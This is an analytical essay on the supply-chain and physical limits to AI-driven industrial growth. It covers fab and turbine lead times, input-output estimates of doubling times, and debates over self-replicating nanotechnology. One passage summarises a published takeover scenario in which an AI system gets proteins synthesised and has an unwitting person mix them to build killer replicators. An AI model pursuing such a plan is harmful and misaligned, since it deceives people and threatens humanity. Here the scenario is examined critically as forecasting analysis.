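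Customers who planned ahead have avoided much of this wait. Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a big part of Google's 2026 capital spending went on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029. He does not think power will limit AI in the United States, and he expects ASML to become the main constraint by 2030. There are many ways to generate electricity, including smaller engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries, though these may cost more or take up more land. There is no comparable range of substitutes for ASML's EUV machines.

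The power also has to pass through transformers, which change its voltage. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that a large power transformer took about 128 weeks, or two and a half years, to arrive, and that the type used at power stations took 144 weeks. Manufacturers build most of these to order.

Connecting to the grid can take longer still. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from connection request to operation. Grid operators spend part of this time studying how each proposed project would affect the lines, and often many of those projects are never built. A data centre with its own generators can start without a full connection, as xAI's did in Memphis.

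### Colossus in 122 days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 2024. xAI and Nvidia, which supplied the 100,000 processors, said the work took 122 days. According to Nvidia, training began 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived.

xAI started with an empty factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux, so it already had a very large building on an industrial site. Nvidia's processors came from existing production lines. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, and xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran them for about a year before the county issued a permit, over the objections of residents and environmental groups, while the company maintained that temporary turbines did not need one.

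The 122 days are a good measure of how quickly a determined company can install computers, cooling and wiring when all the parts are already for sale. They do not include the time it took to make the processors and turbines or to build the factory. Colossus also drew only about 150 megawatts at first, so reaching a gigawatt would have taken about seven such sites.

A large data centre built on bare ground takes longer, but still much less time than a fab. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, began construction in June 2024 and had the first buildings running by September 2025. A company could do this at many sites at once if it had enough electricians and equipment.

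### Willow Run's slow start

Industry has also switched to new products quickly in wartime. In early 1941 the carmaker Ford proposed to mass-produce the B-24 bomber, and that spring it began building a plant for it at Willow Run, near Detroit. Consolidated Aircraft was already making the B-24, so Ford could study a working production line and a finished design.

Ford completed its first bombers at Willow Run in the autumn of 1942, but had built only a few dozen by the end of the year. It had made heavy steel dies to stamp out parts, as it did for cars, and the air force's frequent design changes made many of the dies useless. The plant was also far from most workers' homes, and many new workers soon quit or joined the armed forces. At its peak in 1944, the plant built about one bomber an hour.

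Reaching that rate took roughly three years from the first plan, in wartime and with the government as a guaranteed buyer. A superintelligence could have saved much of the time Ford spent turning Consolidated's drawings into tools, and might have warned that steel dies were poorly suited to a design that was still changing. It would have had more difficulty finding housing for the workers. Willow Run resembles Wei's description of a fab, in which the building goes up fairly quickly and full output comes much later.

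The American government stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942, which freed workers, machine tools and steel for war production within months. A government that wanted AI computing as urgently could redirect chips in the same way, but it could not get memory from plants that had not yet been built.

### The longest chain

The table shows how long it takes to get more of each item. The times are for a new customer or a new plant. A customer who has already reserved a place waits less.

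| Item | Time | Main cause of delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip from an existing line | About 3 months | Physical process and queues | Semiconductor Engineering |
| Fab at full output | 3–5 years | Construction, installation and learning | SemiWiki |
| EUV machine | About 2 years | Supplier's capacity | Tom's Hardware |
| Extra memory wafers | At least 4–5 years | Supplier's capacity | Digital Watch |
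| Memory packaging plant | About 3 years | Construction and installation | Asianet Newsable |
| Large gas turbine | About 5 years | Supplier's capacity | Jaffe |
| Large transformer | About 2½ years | Supplier's capacity | Wood Mackenzie |
| Data centre | 4–15 months | Construction, power and permits | xAI, Crusoe |

Most of these items can be ordered at the same time, so the total time depends on the longest sequence of steps that must happen in order. The gas turbine has the longest sequence, since it takes about five years to arrive and then has to be installed, but a buyer can use another source of power or pay someone for an earlier slot. The wait for new memory is nearly as long and much harder to avoid. Chey estimates that a new memory plant ordered in late 2026 would add wafers in 2030 or 2031. Those wafers would then need a few months of processing and packaging.

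If the whole chip industry tried to expand at once, ASML would have to enlarge its own factories before it could equip the extra fabs, and Zeiss would have to make more mirrors before ASML could finish the machines. How much these extra steps slow the growth of automated industry depends on how fast each supplier can reproduce its own equipment.

### Which delays could a superintelligence shorten?

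Advice alone could increase useful computing within months. If a superintelligence raised the yield of a production line from 60 to 75 per cent, the fab would get a quarter more working chips from the same wafers. A program that did the same work with half the computation would let a one-gigawatt data centre do the work of two, and the owner could install it immediately. Better scheduling could shorten queues inside fabs and help customers exchange places in the queues for turbines. These gains are probably the fastest available, but each has a limit. Yield, for example, cannot exceed 100 per cent.

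Advice would help less with permits, because some laws require officials to hear objections before they decide. But a superintelligence could choose sites where approval is quick. TSMC waited longer for permits in Arizona than in Taiwan, which suggests that much of this delay depends on the place and that a government could remove it if it wanted to.

Money can shorten delays that come from caution. According to Patel's interview, a gigawatt of computing rents for $10–13 billion a year, so having it one month earlier is worth around $1 billion, which would pay for many night shifts and a lot of spare equipment. Turbine makers have expanded more slowly than their order books seem to justify, partly because they enlarged their factories for an American boom around 2000 and orders then collapsed. A superintelligence with enough money could pay for a new factory itself and take on the risk.

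Making more EUV machines, memory wafers, turbines or transformers eventually requires more factories, which take time to build even when the money is available. A superintelligence could save time by designing the factories, finding bottlenecks in advance and ordering parts early. TSMC's schedule in Tainan suggests that a fab repeating a known process can be built in under two years, and a transformer factory should be simpler.

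Some of the remaining time is taken up by physical processes. Concrete has to harden, a mirror has to be polished and measured repeatedly, and a wafer has to go through its steps in order. Nobody has published an estimate of how much faster a fab could be built, or how far a chip's three months could be shortened, if cost did not matter. The hot lots take less than three months, but even if a chip took half that time, an engineer could make only about eight consecutive attempts a year.

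## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

If machines did all the work, industry could put most of its output into building more industry, and its growth would depend on how quickly the whole chain of factories and suppliers could reproduce itself. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) and Damon Binder have each estimated that the chain could double in about a year. Davidson and Hadshar used short calculations in *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought that they called a rough research note. Binder used official records of what each American industry buys and owns.

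### AI-directed workers

Davidson and Hadshar expect automated industry to arrive later than automated thinking. The owner of a trained AI system can run millions of copies at once, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design. Until there are enough robots, AI systems would direct manual workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that a system could watch and advise them as they worked.

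*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Better advice would make each worker about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better planning would make firms about three times as productive, and office workers who moved into manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Together these gains multiply to twelve, which the paper rounds to ten. The forum version of the paper puts this increase "within a few years".

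The threefold gain from better planning looks too high, because the most productive firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, and planning alone would not provide that equipment. In the third part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that an American plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than an average one. He thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps, because the rest reflects prices, location and measurement error. That suggests a gain of roughly 17 per cent. His figure is not directly comparable with worker productivity, because it counts equipment and materials as inputs. But a tenfold rise in physical output would need far more steel and electricity, however well the workers were directed, so it seems unlikely before many new mines, mills and power stations are ready.

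### How soon could a factory pay for itself?

Once robots can replace the workers, Davidson and Hadshar ask how long today's factories would take to produce their own value in new equipment. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using physical capital worth $5.4 trillion, so the time is

5.4/2.6 = 2.1 years.

(The note prints billions instead of trillions and gives the ratio upside down, but its answer of about two years is right.)

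Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the robots would cost money. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management might cut the time by a factor of two to four. They settle on roughly a year or less.

The simple ratio also leaves out continuous reinvestment and equipment wear, which largely cancel. Factories that reinvest continuously would grow at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of their equipment needed replacing each year, growth would fall to 0.38 a year and doubling would take 1.8 years.

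The paper's second estimate starts with a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, and is twice as productive in each, would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They accept that a five-month doubling is too fast for a whole industry. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, which the manufacturer spreads over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories had to double every year, that part of the cost would be ten times higher. Builders would also have to finish factories in weeks to keep up with a five-month doubling. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour might then halve it.

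*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation. A robot that replaces a worker on $50,000 a year earns its owner at least $250,000 and costs about $25,000 to run, so the number of robots could double within months. Outside investment might make that number grow even faster, until the market was saturated.

Both calculations value a robot's work at human wages. As robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall, but each new robot would still need metal, motors and factory space. The payback time is therefore better evidence of how eagerly people would invest in the first robots than of how fast a large number could multiply. Davidson and Hadshar also give this method less weight, and their estimate of the doubling time varies from about a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

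### A two-product economy

The factory calculation counts only manufacturing's own equipment, but factories also depend on mines, power stations and builders. Binder's method includes these suppliers. In a hypothetical example, an economy makes only machines and robots. Robots do all the work, nothing wears out, and the owners reinvest everything. The table shows how much equipment is needed to produce one unit a year.

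| Product | Machines tied up | Robots tied up |
|---|---|---|
| One machine a year | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| One robot a year | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Suppose the economy makes 100 machines and 43 robots a year. According to the table, this ties up about 146 machines and 63 robots. New production adds to both stocks at the same rate, because 100/146 and 43/63 are both about 0.685. The economy can therefore keep growing in this mix without running short of either product. In mathematical terms, the table is a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 1.459, and the growth rate is

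g = 1/1.459 = 0.685 a year.

With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is ln 2/0.685, or 1.0 year.

Now suppose each new machine or robot takes T years to be installed and start work. Equipment that starts work today was made T years ago, when output was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT). The growth rate then has to satisfy

g × e^(gT) = 0.685.

| Delay before new equipment starts work | Doubling time |
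|---|---|
| None | 1.0 year |
| 6 months | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years |

Long delays also reduce the benefit of better engineering. If a superintelligence halved the equipment needed for every product, the doubling time would fall from 1.0 year to 0.5 with no delay, but only from 2.4 years to 1.7 with a three-year delay.

### The American tables

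Binder replaces the invented figures with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of an economy described this way. Other official tables show how much equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out. The technical series uses the 398 industries that Binder could match to a product, and adds one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres.

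The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for plants that keep their current hours and for plants that run day and night with pauses for maintenance. Converted into doubling times, in years, they are:

| Costs included, added one at a time | Current hours | Day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier minerals and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
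| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Robots add little to the doubling time because they are a small part of the equipment an industrial economy needs. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, an economy running day and night would double in 1.5 years, before adding the later costs in the table. Today's economy grows much more slowly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be of little use without people to staff them.

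Binder assumes an average construction wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders buy materials gradually during construction, so an average wait of six months corresponds to a project lasting about a year. If the average wait were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, doubling would still take only about 1.5 years, leaving aside the higher costs of minerals and energy.

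Energy could be a greater constraint. Binder calculates that oil would largely run out by the time the capital stock had quadrupled. With solar power and batteries, or with nuclear power, at the costs expected for 2030, doubling would take about 1.5 years, not counting construction delays. Metals should be less of a problem. Copper ore would get poorer, but most electrical equipment could use aluminium, which is plentiful.

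The tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates, so the result is not specific to the United States. The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their factory calculation, and both studies use figures from the same American statistical agency.

### Getting from today's economy to that one

In an economy growing at the maximum rate, machinery would make up about 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent now, and construction would make up a fifth. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out how fast the American economy could change without reducing what people consume today. Binder groups the industries into 71 sectors and measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity. Every industry needs power, and power stations require a lot of capital, so utilities grow more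 slowly than machinery or metals.

With plants running day and night and no construction delays, the output of utilities would double in 2.4 years and double again 1.4 years later. With a half-year delay and half of total output reinvested, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. In the first case, there would be more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first because investors would be competing for machines and builders. More people might also work in factories during these years.

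The four or five years begin when AI can do all human cognitive work and designs exist for robots that can use it. Any time needed to develop those robots is additional.

Grouping industries into broad sectors can also hide a shortage of one essential product. Machinery as a whole could double within months in Binder's model, because the economy could divert steel and workers to it. But machinery includes the machines that print advanced chips, and ASML's capacity to make them would take about 2.6 years to double at its planned rate of expansion.

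In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that chip production might be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital needed and that more production could make up for long lead times. He acknowledged that his model might have obscured the problem by including chip production in a larger sector. Another reader pointed out that older kinds of chip, which do not need extreme ultraviolet machines, would be easier to scale up. That would help with simple controllers, but the data centres that run the AI systems use advanced chips.

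Binder's calculation counts only the time it takes to make and install something as a construction delay, so it excludes the queues for turbines and transformers. That is reasonable for an economy in which every supplier already grows at the same rate. During the transition, though, some suppliers would be much too small, and their customers would have to wait.

### Would growth speed up?

Learning curves could make each doubling faster than the last. In the historical figures Davidson and Hadshar compare, production had to double about three times before costs halved in the economy as a whole, and between two and ten times in energy industries. Computer chips improved far faster under Moore's law, but they treat that as an outlier. They conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

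Suppose the time robots take to double in number halves after every three doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. The number of robots grows 512-fold in just over five years, instead of the nine it would take if every doubling took a year. If this pattern continued, the number would become infinite after six years, so physical limits would have to end the pattern before then.

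The growth rate doubles only if everything robots depend on also takes less to produce. In the two-product economy, halving the machines and robots needed to make a robot, but not those needed to make a machine, cuts the doubling time only from 1.01 years to 0.92. Davidson and Hadshar recognise that factories, machines or infrastructure could limit the growth of the whole system if they improved more slowly than robots.

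Binder finds that industry could also grow faster by using methods that already exist or once did. Owners could stop building offices for staff they no longer employ. They could also choose cheap equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. The maximum growth rate of American industry has more than halved since 1947, because firms have replaced workers with expensive machinery, so some owners might even go back to older methods. If robots were cheap, a 1947 steel mill that needs many workers and little machinery could be the better choice. Such changes bring Binder's central estimate of the doubling time down to between four and eight months, before allowing for consumption.

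Old production figures describe what firms achieved when experienced workers used those methods. Some of those workers' know-how may have been lost since, as happened with Fogbank. A superintelligence might design a better mill that needed little machinery, but it would have to run one before relying on the 1947 figures.

### Know-how outside the tables

Input-output tables record how much steel an aircraft factory buys, but not what its workers know. Binder counts only equipment and structures as capital, leaving out software and research, which American statisticians record separately. Leaving out knowledge is reasonable when it is stored in files, which cost almost nothing to copy, but less reasonable when it is tacit. Binder assumes that AI systems can already do the work and that the research needed to create robot workers is finished, so his growth rate is not evidence that AI systems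 would acquire the know-how quickly.

The tables also describe an economy in which most plants had been running for years. A fast-growing industry would have many more new ones. Suppose equipment in the two-product economy produces half its normal output during its first year, while its operators solve the usual early problems. Doubling then takes 1.3 years instead of 1.0, and about 42 per cent of all equipment is less than a year old. If the early problems last two years, the longest TSMC's chief executive allows for a new fab to ramp up, doubling takes 1.5 years.

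Having to learn how to run each new plant slows growth but doesn't stop it. AI systems that shared everything they learned would probably shorten this learning period at later plants, as Intel did by copying its plants exactly. A missing technique is more serious if the product doesn't work without it. Industries that use the product then have to wait, switch to a substitute or rely on existing suppliers.

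### The last task in twenty

People might also have to keep doing some of the work, but Binder argues that this would limit growth less than it seems. If machines could do 19 tasks out of 20, everyone who used to do those 19 could move to the last one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects machines to have learned the last task by then.

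This assumes that people are interchangeable. That is reasonable for a job most people can learn quickly, such as putting parts in a box for a robot, but not if the last task left to people is correcting the surface of a mirror for an extreme ultraviolet machine and only a few hundred people can do it. If training increased their number by 10 per cent a year, and each mirror took as much of their time as before, output would double only every seven years. AI coaching could speed up the training, and a superintelligence might redesign the mirrors to require less skill, but both would take time.

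The economists Jones and Tonetti study how such "weak links" affect growth in general. In their model, every task is essential, so total production stays finite even if output from some tasks is unlimited. They use evidence on American automation over the past 70 years to simulate the effects of AI.

A simple version of a weak-link model shows how much depends on whether people can change jobs. Let a be the share of tasks that machines do, X their output compared with today, and H the output of the tasks left to people. If more of one task can partly make up for less of another, total output might be

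Y = 1/(a/X + (1 − a)/H).

This has the same form as Amdahl's law. When machines do 95 per cent of tasks and produce an unlimited amount, the first term disappears and Y equals 20 × H. If people stay in their old jobs, H is 1 and output can rise at most twentyfold. If they all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, H is 20 and the limit is 400-fold. Binder's twentyfold figure rests on the stricter assumption that every product needs the tasks in fixed proportions, in which case output could not rise at all if nobody could change jobs.

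How long human labour limits growth depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economy with one cognitive task and one physical task. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception are often harder for computers than reasoning. In one example, total computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year, and machines take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years. People continue to do the physical task for decades longer, until some point before the hundredth year.

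That long wait comes mainly from assuming that physical work needs far more computing and that computing grows at a fixed, modest rate. At 22 per cent a year, a tenfold increase takes about 11.5 years. If automated industry doubled the supply of computing every year, the same increase would take 3.3 years. But more computing would not help with a task that lacked data or suitable hands.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, economic activity generates data that let machines take over more tasks. Output can then become infinite in a finite time, even if machines and people are poor substitutes at any one moment. If output Y is productivity A multiplied by capital, and productivity rises with output as Y^ω, where ω is greater than zero, then a larger economy grows at a faster rate. Nothing physical can become infinite, so this result doesn't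 predict a date for full automation. But it shows that a weak link limits growth permanently only if machines never learn the task. For know-how that leaves no record, producing more might not generate the data machines need to learn it.

The podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) covers Binder's series. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the calculations make it hard to argue that factories inherently reproduce too slowly for such growth but don't establish whether machines will be able to do every essential task.

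### NASA's lunar factory

Engineers encountered the weak-link problem in an early design for a factory that could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, outlined such a factory for the Moon. A seed factory of about 100 tonnes would mine lunar soil, make parts from it and build a second factory in about a year.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a 1980 NASA study, uses the term "closure" for the share of itself that a factory could make. It gives 90 to 96 per cent by mass as a realistic figure for a lunar factory. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

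These imports would be easy to supply at first, since the second factory would need only 4 to 10 tonnes. After ten yearly doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and the imports would have totalled roughly 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes. If each new factory needed 5 tonnes and Earth could send only 100 tonnes a year, the number of factories on the Moon would stop doubling after five years, when it reached 32. The Moon could then add only 20 a year, so it would have 132 after ten years instead of 1,024.

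An automated industry on Earth could buy such parts from ordinary companies without needing rockets to deliver them, and it could stockpile them in advance. But chips and precision equipment are still among the hardest products to make, and their makers would have other customers. Halving the amount each new factory needed would only double the number of factories built each year. For the industry to keep doubling, it would have to learn to make the parts itself, or its suppliers would have to keep doubling their output too.

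## Could a superintelligence bypass existing industry?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would not need to copy today's mines, mills and chip plants, because it could design tiny machines that make their own parts and copy themselves, as algae do. A single-celled alga makes all its parts using sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, and it can copy itself in less than a day. NASA's lunar factory, by contrast, would have depended on Earth for its microelectronics.

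One argument that a superintelligence could bypass existing industry starts from living cells, which show that a machine can reproduce itself from common materials. On this argument, designing a new self-reproducing machine is mental work, which a superintelligence does well. A laboratory that already takes orders could make the first one, which would then multiply far faster than any factory could.

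### From Drexler's factories to Yudkowsky's replicators

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the underlying technology, which he calls molecular manufacturing, in a 1981 paper and made it famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Machines would position reactive molecules precisely instead of leaving them to collide at random in a liquid. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes the mature version, a "nanofactory" that might fit on a desk and would turn common materials into whatever a data file specified.

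Drexler expects small machines to be extremely productive. A part of length L moving at speed v takes about L/v to complete a movement. At the same speed, a machine a million times smaller makes a million times as many movements a second and processes its own weight in material a million times as often. If an ordinary factory took a year to process its own weight, one a million times smaller would take about half a minute, provided it could maintain that speed and remove the heat.

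Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses this technology in an example of how an AI system could kill everyone. The system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a primitive nanofactory, which builds better machines that multiply using sunlight and elements from the air. He calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also includes artificial ribosomes (the structures in cells that make proteins) and tiny molecular machines. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they acknowledge that these particular technologies are speculative, but they are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits somehow.

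Yudkowsky's machines would have to do more than Drexler's. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a device that needs electricity, cooling and a supply of simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or propane. It could replace many factories, but it would still depend on power stations and gas wells. Yudkowsky's machines would operate in the open, so they would also have to collect their own energy and materials.

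### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from biology that a superintelligence could bypass existing industry in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. Ribosomes assemble proteins according to genetic instructions, and much the same ribosomes do this in bacteria and porcupines. They can also produce other materials indirectly, since some proteins control how minerals harden into bone.

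Self-replication from common materials is therefore possible. But a superintelligence would run on computer chips, which no organism makes. Human brains compute on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how to run an existing AI system on living tissue. Until the replicators could build computers, the superintelligence would still depend on chip factories. Some of the materials replicators would need are also scarce. *grey goo is unlikely* points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

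Yudkowsky and Soares think a designer could do much better than evolution, which rarely produces a set of changes that are useful only in combination. For example, the nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx runs about fifteen feet, down the neck and back up, because the same route was direct in fish. Proteins are also a weak building material. By Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond.

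Those weak forces do, however, let a protein fold by itself in water. Diamond parts do not assemble themselves this way, so a machine has to put the atoms in place. The material that a laboratory can most easily supply would therefore not make the strongest machines.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit in a speck of material a two-hundredth of an inch wide. The storage element in a two-terabyte memory card is about five times as wide and holds a fifty-seventh as much. Feynman's physics was a good guide to what was possible, but getting this close to the density he calculated took more than sixty years and a worldwide chip industry. The example therefore doesn't suggest that a superintelligence could reach that density quickly without such an industry.

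### Drexler against Smalley

The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines were impossible. He thought a machine would need several tiny "fingers" at once to control every atom in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and the atoms would stick to them. He and Drexler debated this in letters published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

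Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours, and enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water and so could never make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that machines could bring molecules together without a liquid. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

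Smalley overstated the need for water, since chemists already knew that some enzymes work in other liquids with almost no water. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said that no scientist had been willing to endorse that part of the argument. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. However, nobody had built one of his machines, and only experiments can settle Smalley's doubt about how many reactions are reliable. If few are, a designer has to find a machine that can copy itself using only those reactions.

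Drexler himself told Smalley that nanofactories would take a "multistage systems engineering effort". Engineers would start with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid, use those to gain limited control over where reactions happen, and then build tools that give better control. A superintelligence could design several stages at once, but it would have to build them in order because each stage supplies the tools for the next.

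### Ten months on a diamond surface

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, reviews researchers' attempts to start developing nanofactories. The Nanofactory Collaboration, founded in the early 2000s, planned to build structures from diamond and similar materials. It hoped to be assembling complex structures in parallel by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all its members worked on theory.

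One of their papers simulated a tool that puts a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small has to hold the pair with a chemical bond rather than a mechanical grip. Once the pair has bonded to the surface, its bond to the tool has to break as the tool pulls away. With germanium atoms at the tip, the pair stayed stuck to the tool in four simulations out of five. With silicon, it stayed stuck every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tool worked every time. titotal was doubtful, and only an experiment could have shown which simulation was right.

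Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the collaboration's only experimental team. After ten months on diamond, the team had a few blurred images from an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. The tip caused much of the difficulty. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. Diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there, and move it back. The team changed to silicon and successfully operated a tiny mechanical switch.

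Physicists have been sliding single atoms across surfaces since about 1990, when researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. Picking up an atom and putting it down reliably is much harder, and Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

A single probe would also be very slow. A piece of diamond that weighs as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, has about 50 billion atoms. A probe that placed two atoms a second would take about 800 years to build it. At the million steps a second that Drexler calculated for his machines, the job would take seven hours, but someone would first have to build a machine that fast.

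Much of the delay for Moriarty's team came from the need for laboratory skill, which also delayed the Glasgow physicists working with sapphire. An AI system might learn this skill well. Moriarty himself has suggested using machine learning to prepare tips and position atoms, and an automated microscope could practise day and night.

### Could a million superintelligences do it in a few years?

titotal guessed that Drexler-style nanofactories, if possible at all, were at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research. Advocates have a poor forecasting record. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010.

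The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could do the job within a few years, not how fast human research moves. He put the chance of a very powerful nanofactory of some kind at about 50 per cent, and of one made of diamond-like material at only about 5 per cent. titotal thought even a million superintelligences would probably fail in that time, but was over 95 per cent confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible. Both said they were guessing.

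They differed mainly over laboratory work. titotal argued that a superintelligence would either have to work at the pace of human technicians or spend more than a few years building an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo thought people following a superintelligence's instructions could work much faster than usual, and that the laboratory might take less than a year with a whole country's help. His estimate assumes the country cooperates openly, while Yudkowsky's scenario requires only one person who doesn't know what he is mixing. Kokotajlo agreed that secrecy would make the work considerably harder.

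Some readers of the LessWrong version of titotal's review objected that the diamond machines were only an example, so their difficulties did not weaken the general claim. Others replied that people should be at least slightly less confident in the claim if the example its supporters chose as the clearest doesn't work. That seems right, though the diamond research provides little evidence about machines made of protein.

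### Proteins to order

Progress in protein design is the best evidence that a superintelligence could quickly bypass existing industry. Companies already make DNA and proteins to order from a sequence the customer specifies. Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could predict how a protein folds, but he writes in *AGI Ruin* that this objection has become rarer since AlphaFold 2.

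Protein designers start with a desired shape and look for a sequence that will produce it, the reverse of what AlphaFold does. In 2003, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington made a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. With the laboratory's AI program RFdiffusion, researchers can often find a protein that sticks to a chosen target by testing fewer than a hundred designs, while earlier methods often required many thousands.

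Better design has already replaced many trials, as the fast route requires. But for a protein, binding to a target is much simpler than building another machine. The design programs, like AlphaFold, learned from measured proteins, and there is no archive of working molecular factories to learn from. titotal also doubts that a protein machine would help make a diamond one, because the chemistry at the tool's tip would be just as difficult and a flexible protein might hold the tool less steadily than a microscope does.

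### Fast doubling after an unknown wait

Davidson and Hadshar treat nanotechnology as the last stage of an industrial explosion, after robot factories, though they allow that it might come earlier. They use living things to estimate how fast a population of machines could eventually double. Some bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to build up a whole economy, so Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. They take a doubling time of days or weeks as a reasonable limit.

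Animals are a doubtful guide to how fast self-replicating machines could multiply. A designed machine might double faster than anything that has evolved, and it might not need a brain if AI systems could send it instructions. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, so their doubling times leave out the time and land needed to grow it. Algae make their own food but need light. A well-run pond yields roughly 20 grams of dry algae per square metre a day. At that rate, a million tonnes of algae would need 50,000 square kilometres, about the area of Costa Rica, to double in a day. A machine that used sunlight ten times as efficiently would reach the same limit between three and four doublings later.

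A possible doubling time is no help in estimating how long the first replicator would take to develop. If development takes time D, and the replicators then double every d days from a starting mass m to a mass M, the total time is

T = D + d × log₂(M/m).

A replicator that starts at a trillionth of a gram must double about 80 times to reach a million tonnes. Even with unlimited light and materials, this would take 80 days at one doubling a day, or ten days at one every three hours. If developing the replicator took ten years, the faster doubling rate would shorten the whole project by only about 2 per cent.

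### How many rounds of experiment?

Ordering many designs at once can make up for missing know-how about individual parts. A bacterial ribosome has more than 50 proteins. Suppose a new device also needed 50, and each design had a one-in-five chance of working, independently of the rest. With 40 designs for each part, or 2,000 in all, a single round would have a 99 per cent chance of yielding at least one working version of every part.

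Getting the parts to work together is harder, because some faults appear only in the assembled device. If development has ten sequential stages and each round of making and testing takes three weeks, the work takes a little over a year with two rounds per stage and eleven and a half years with 20. Nobody has good evidence for the number of stages or rounds. *AGI Ruin* itself says that a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive to use as training, so an AI system would have to apply abilities it had learned elsewhere.

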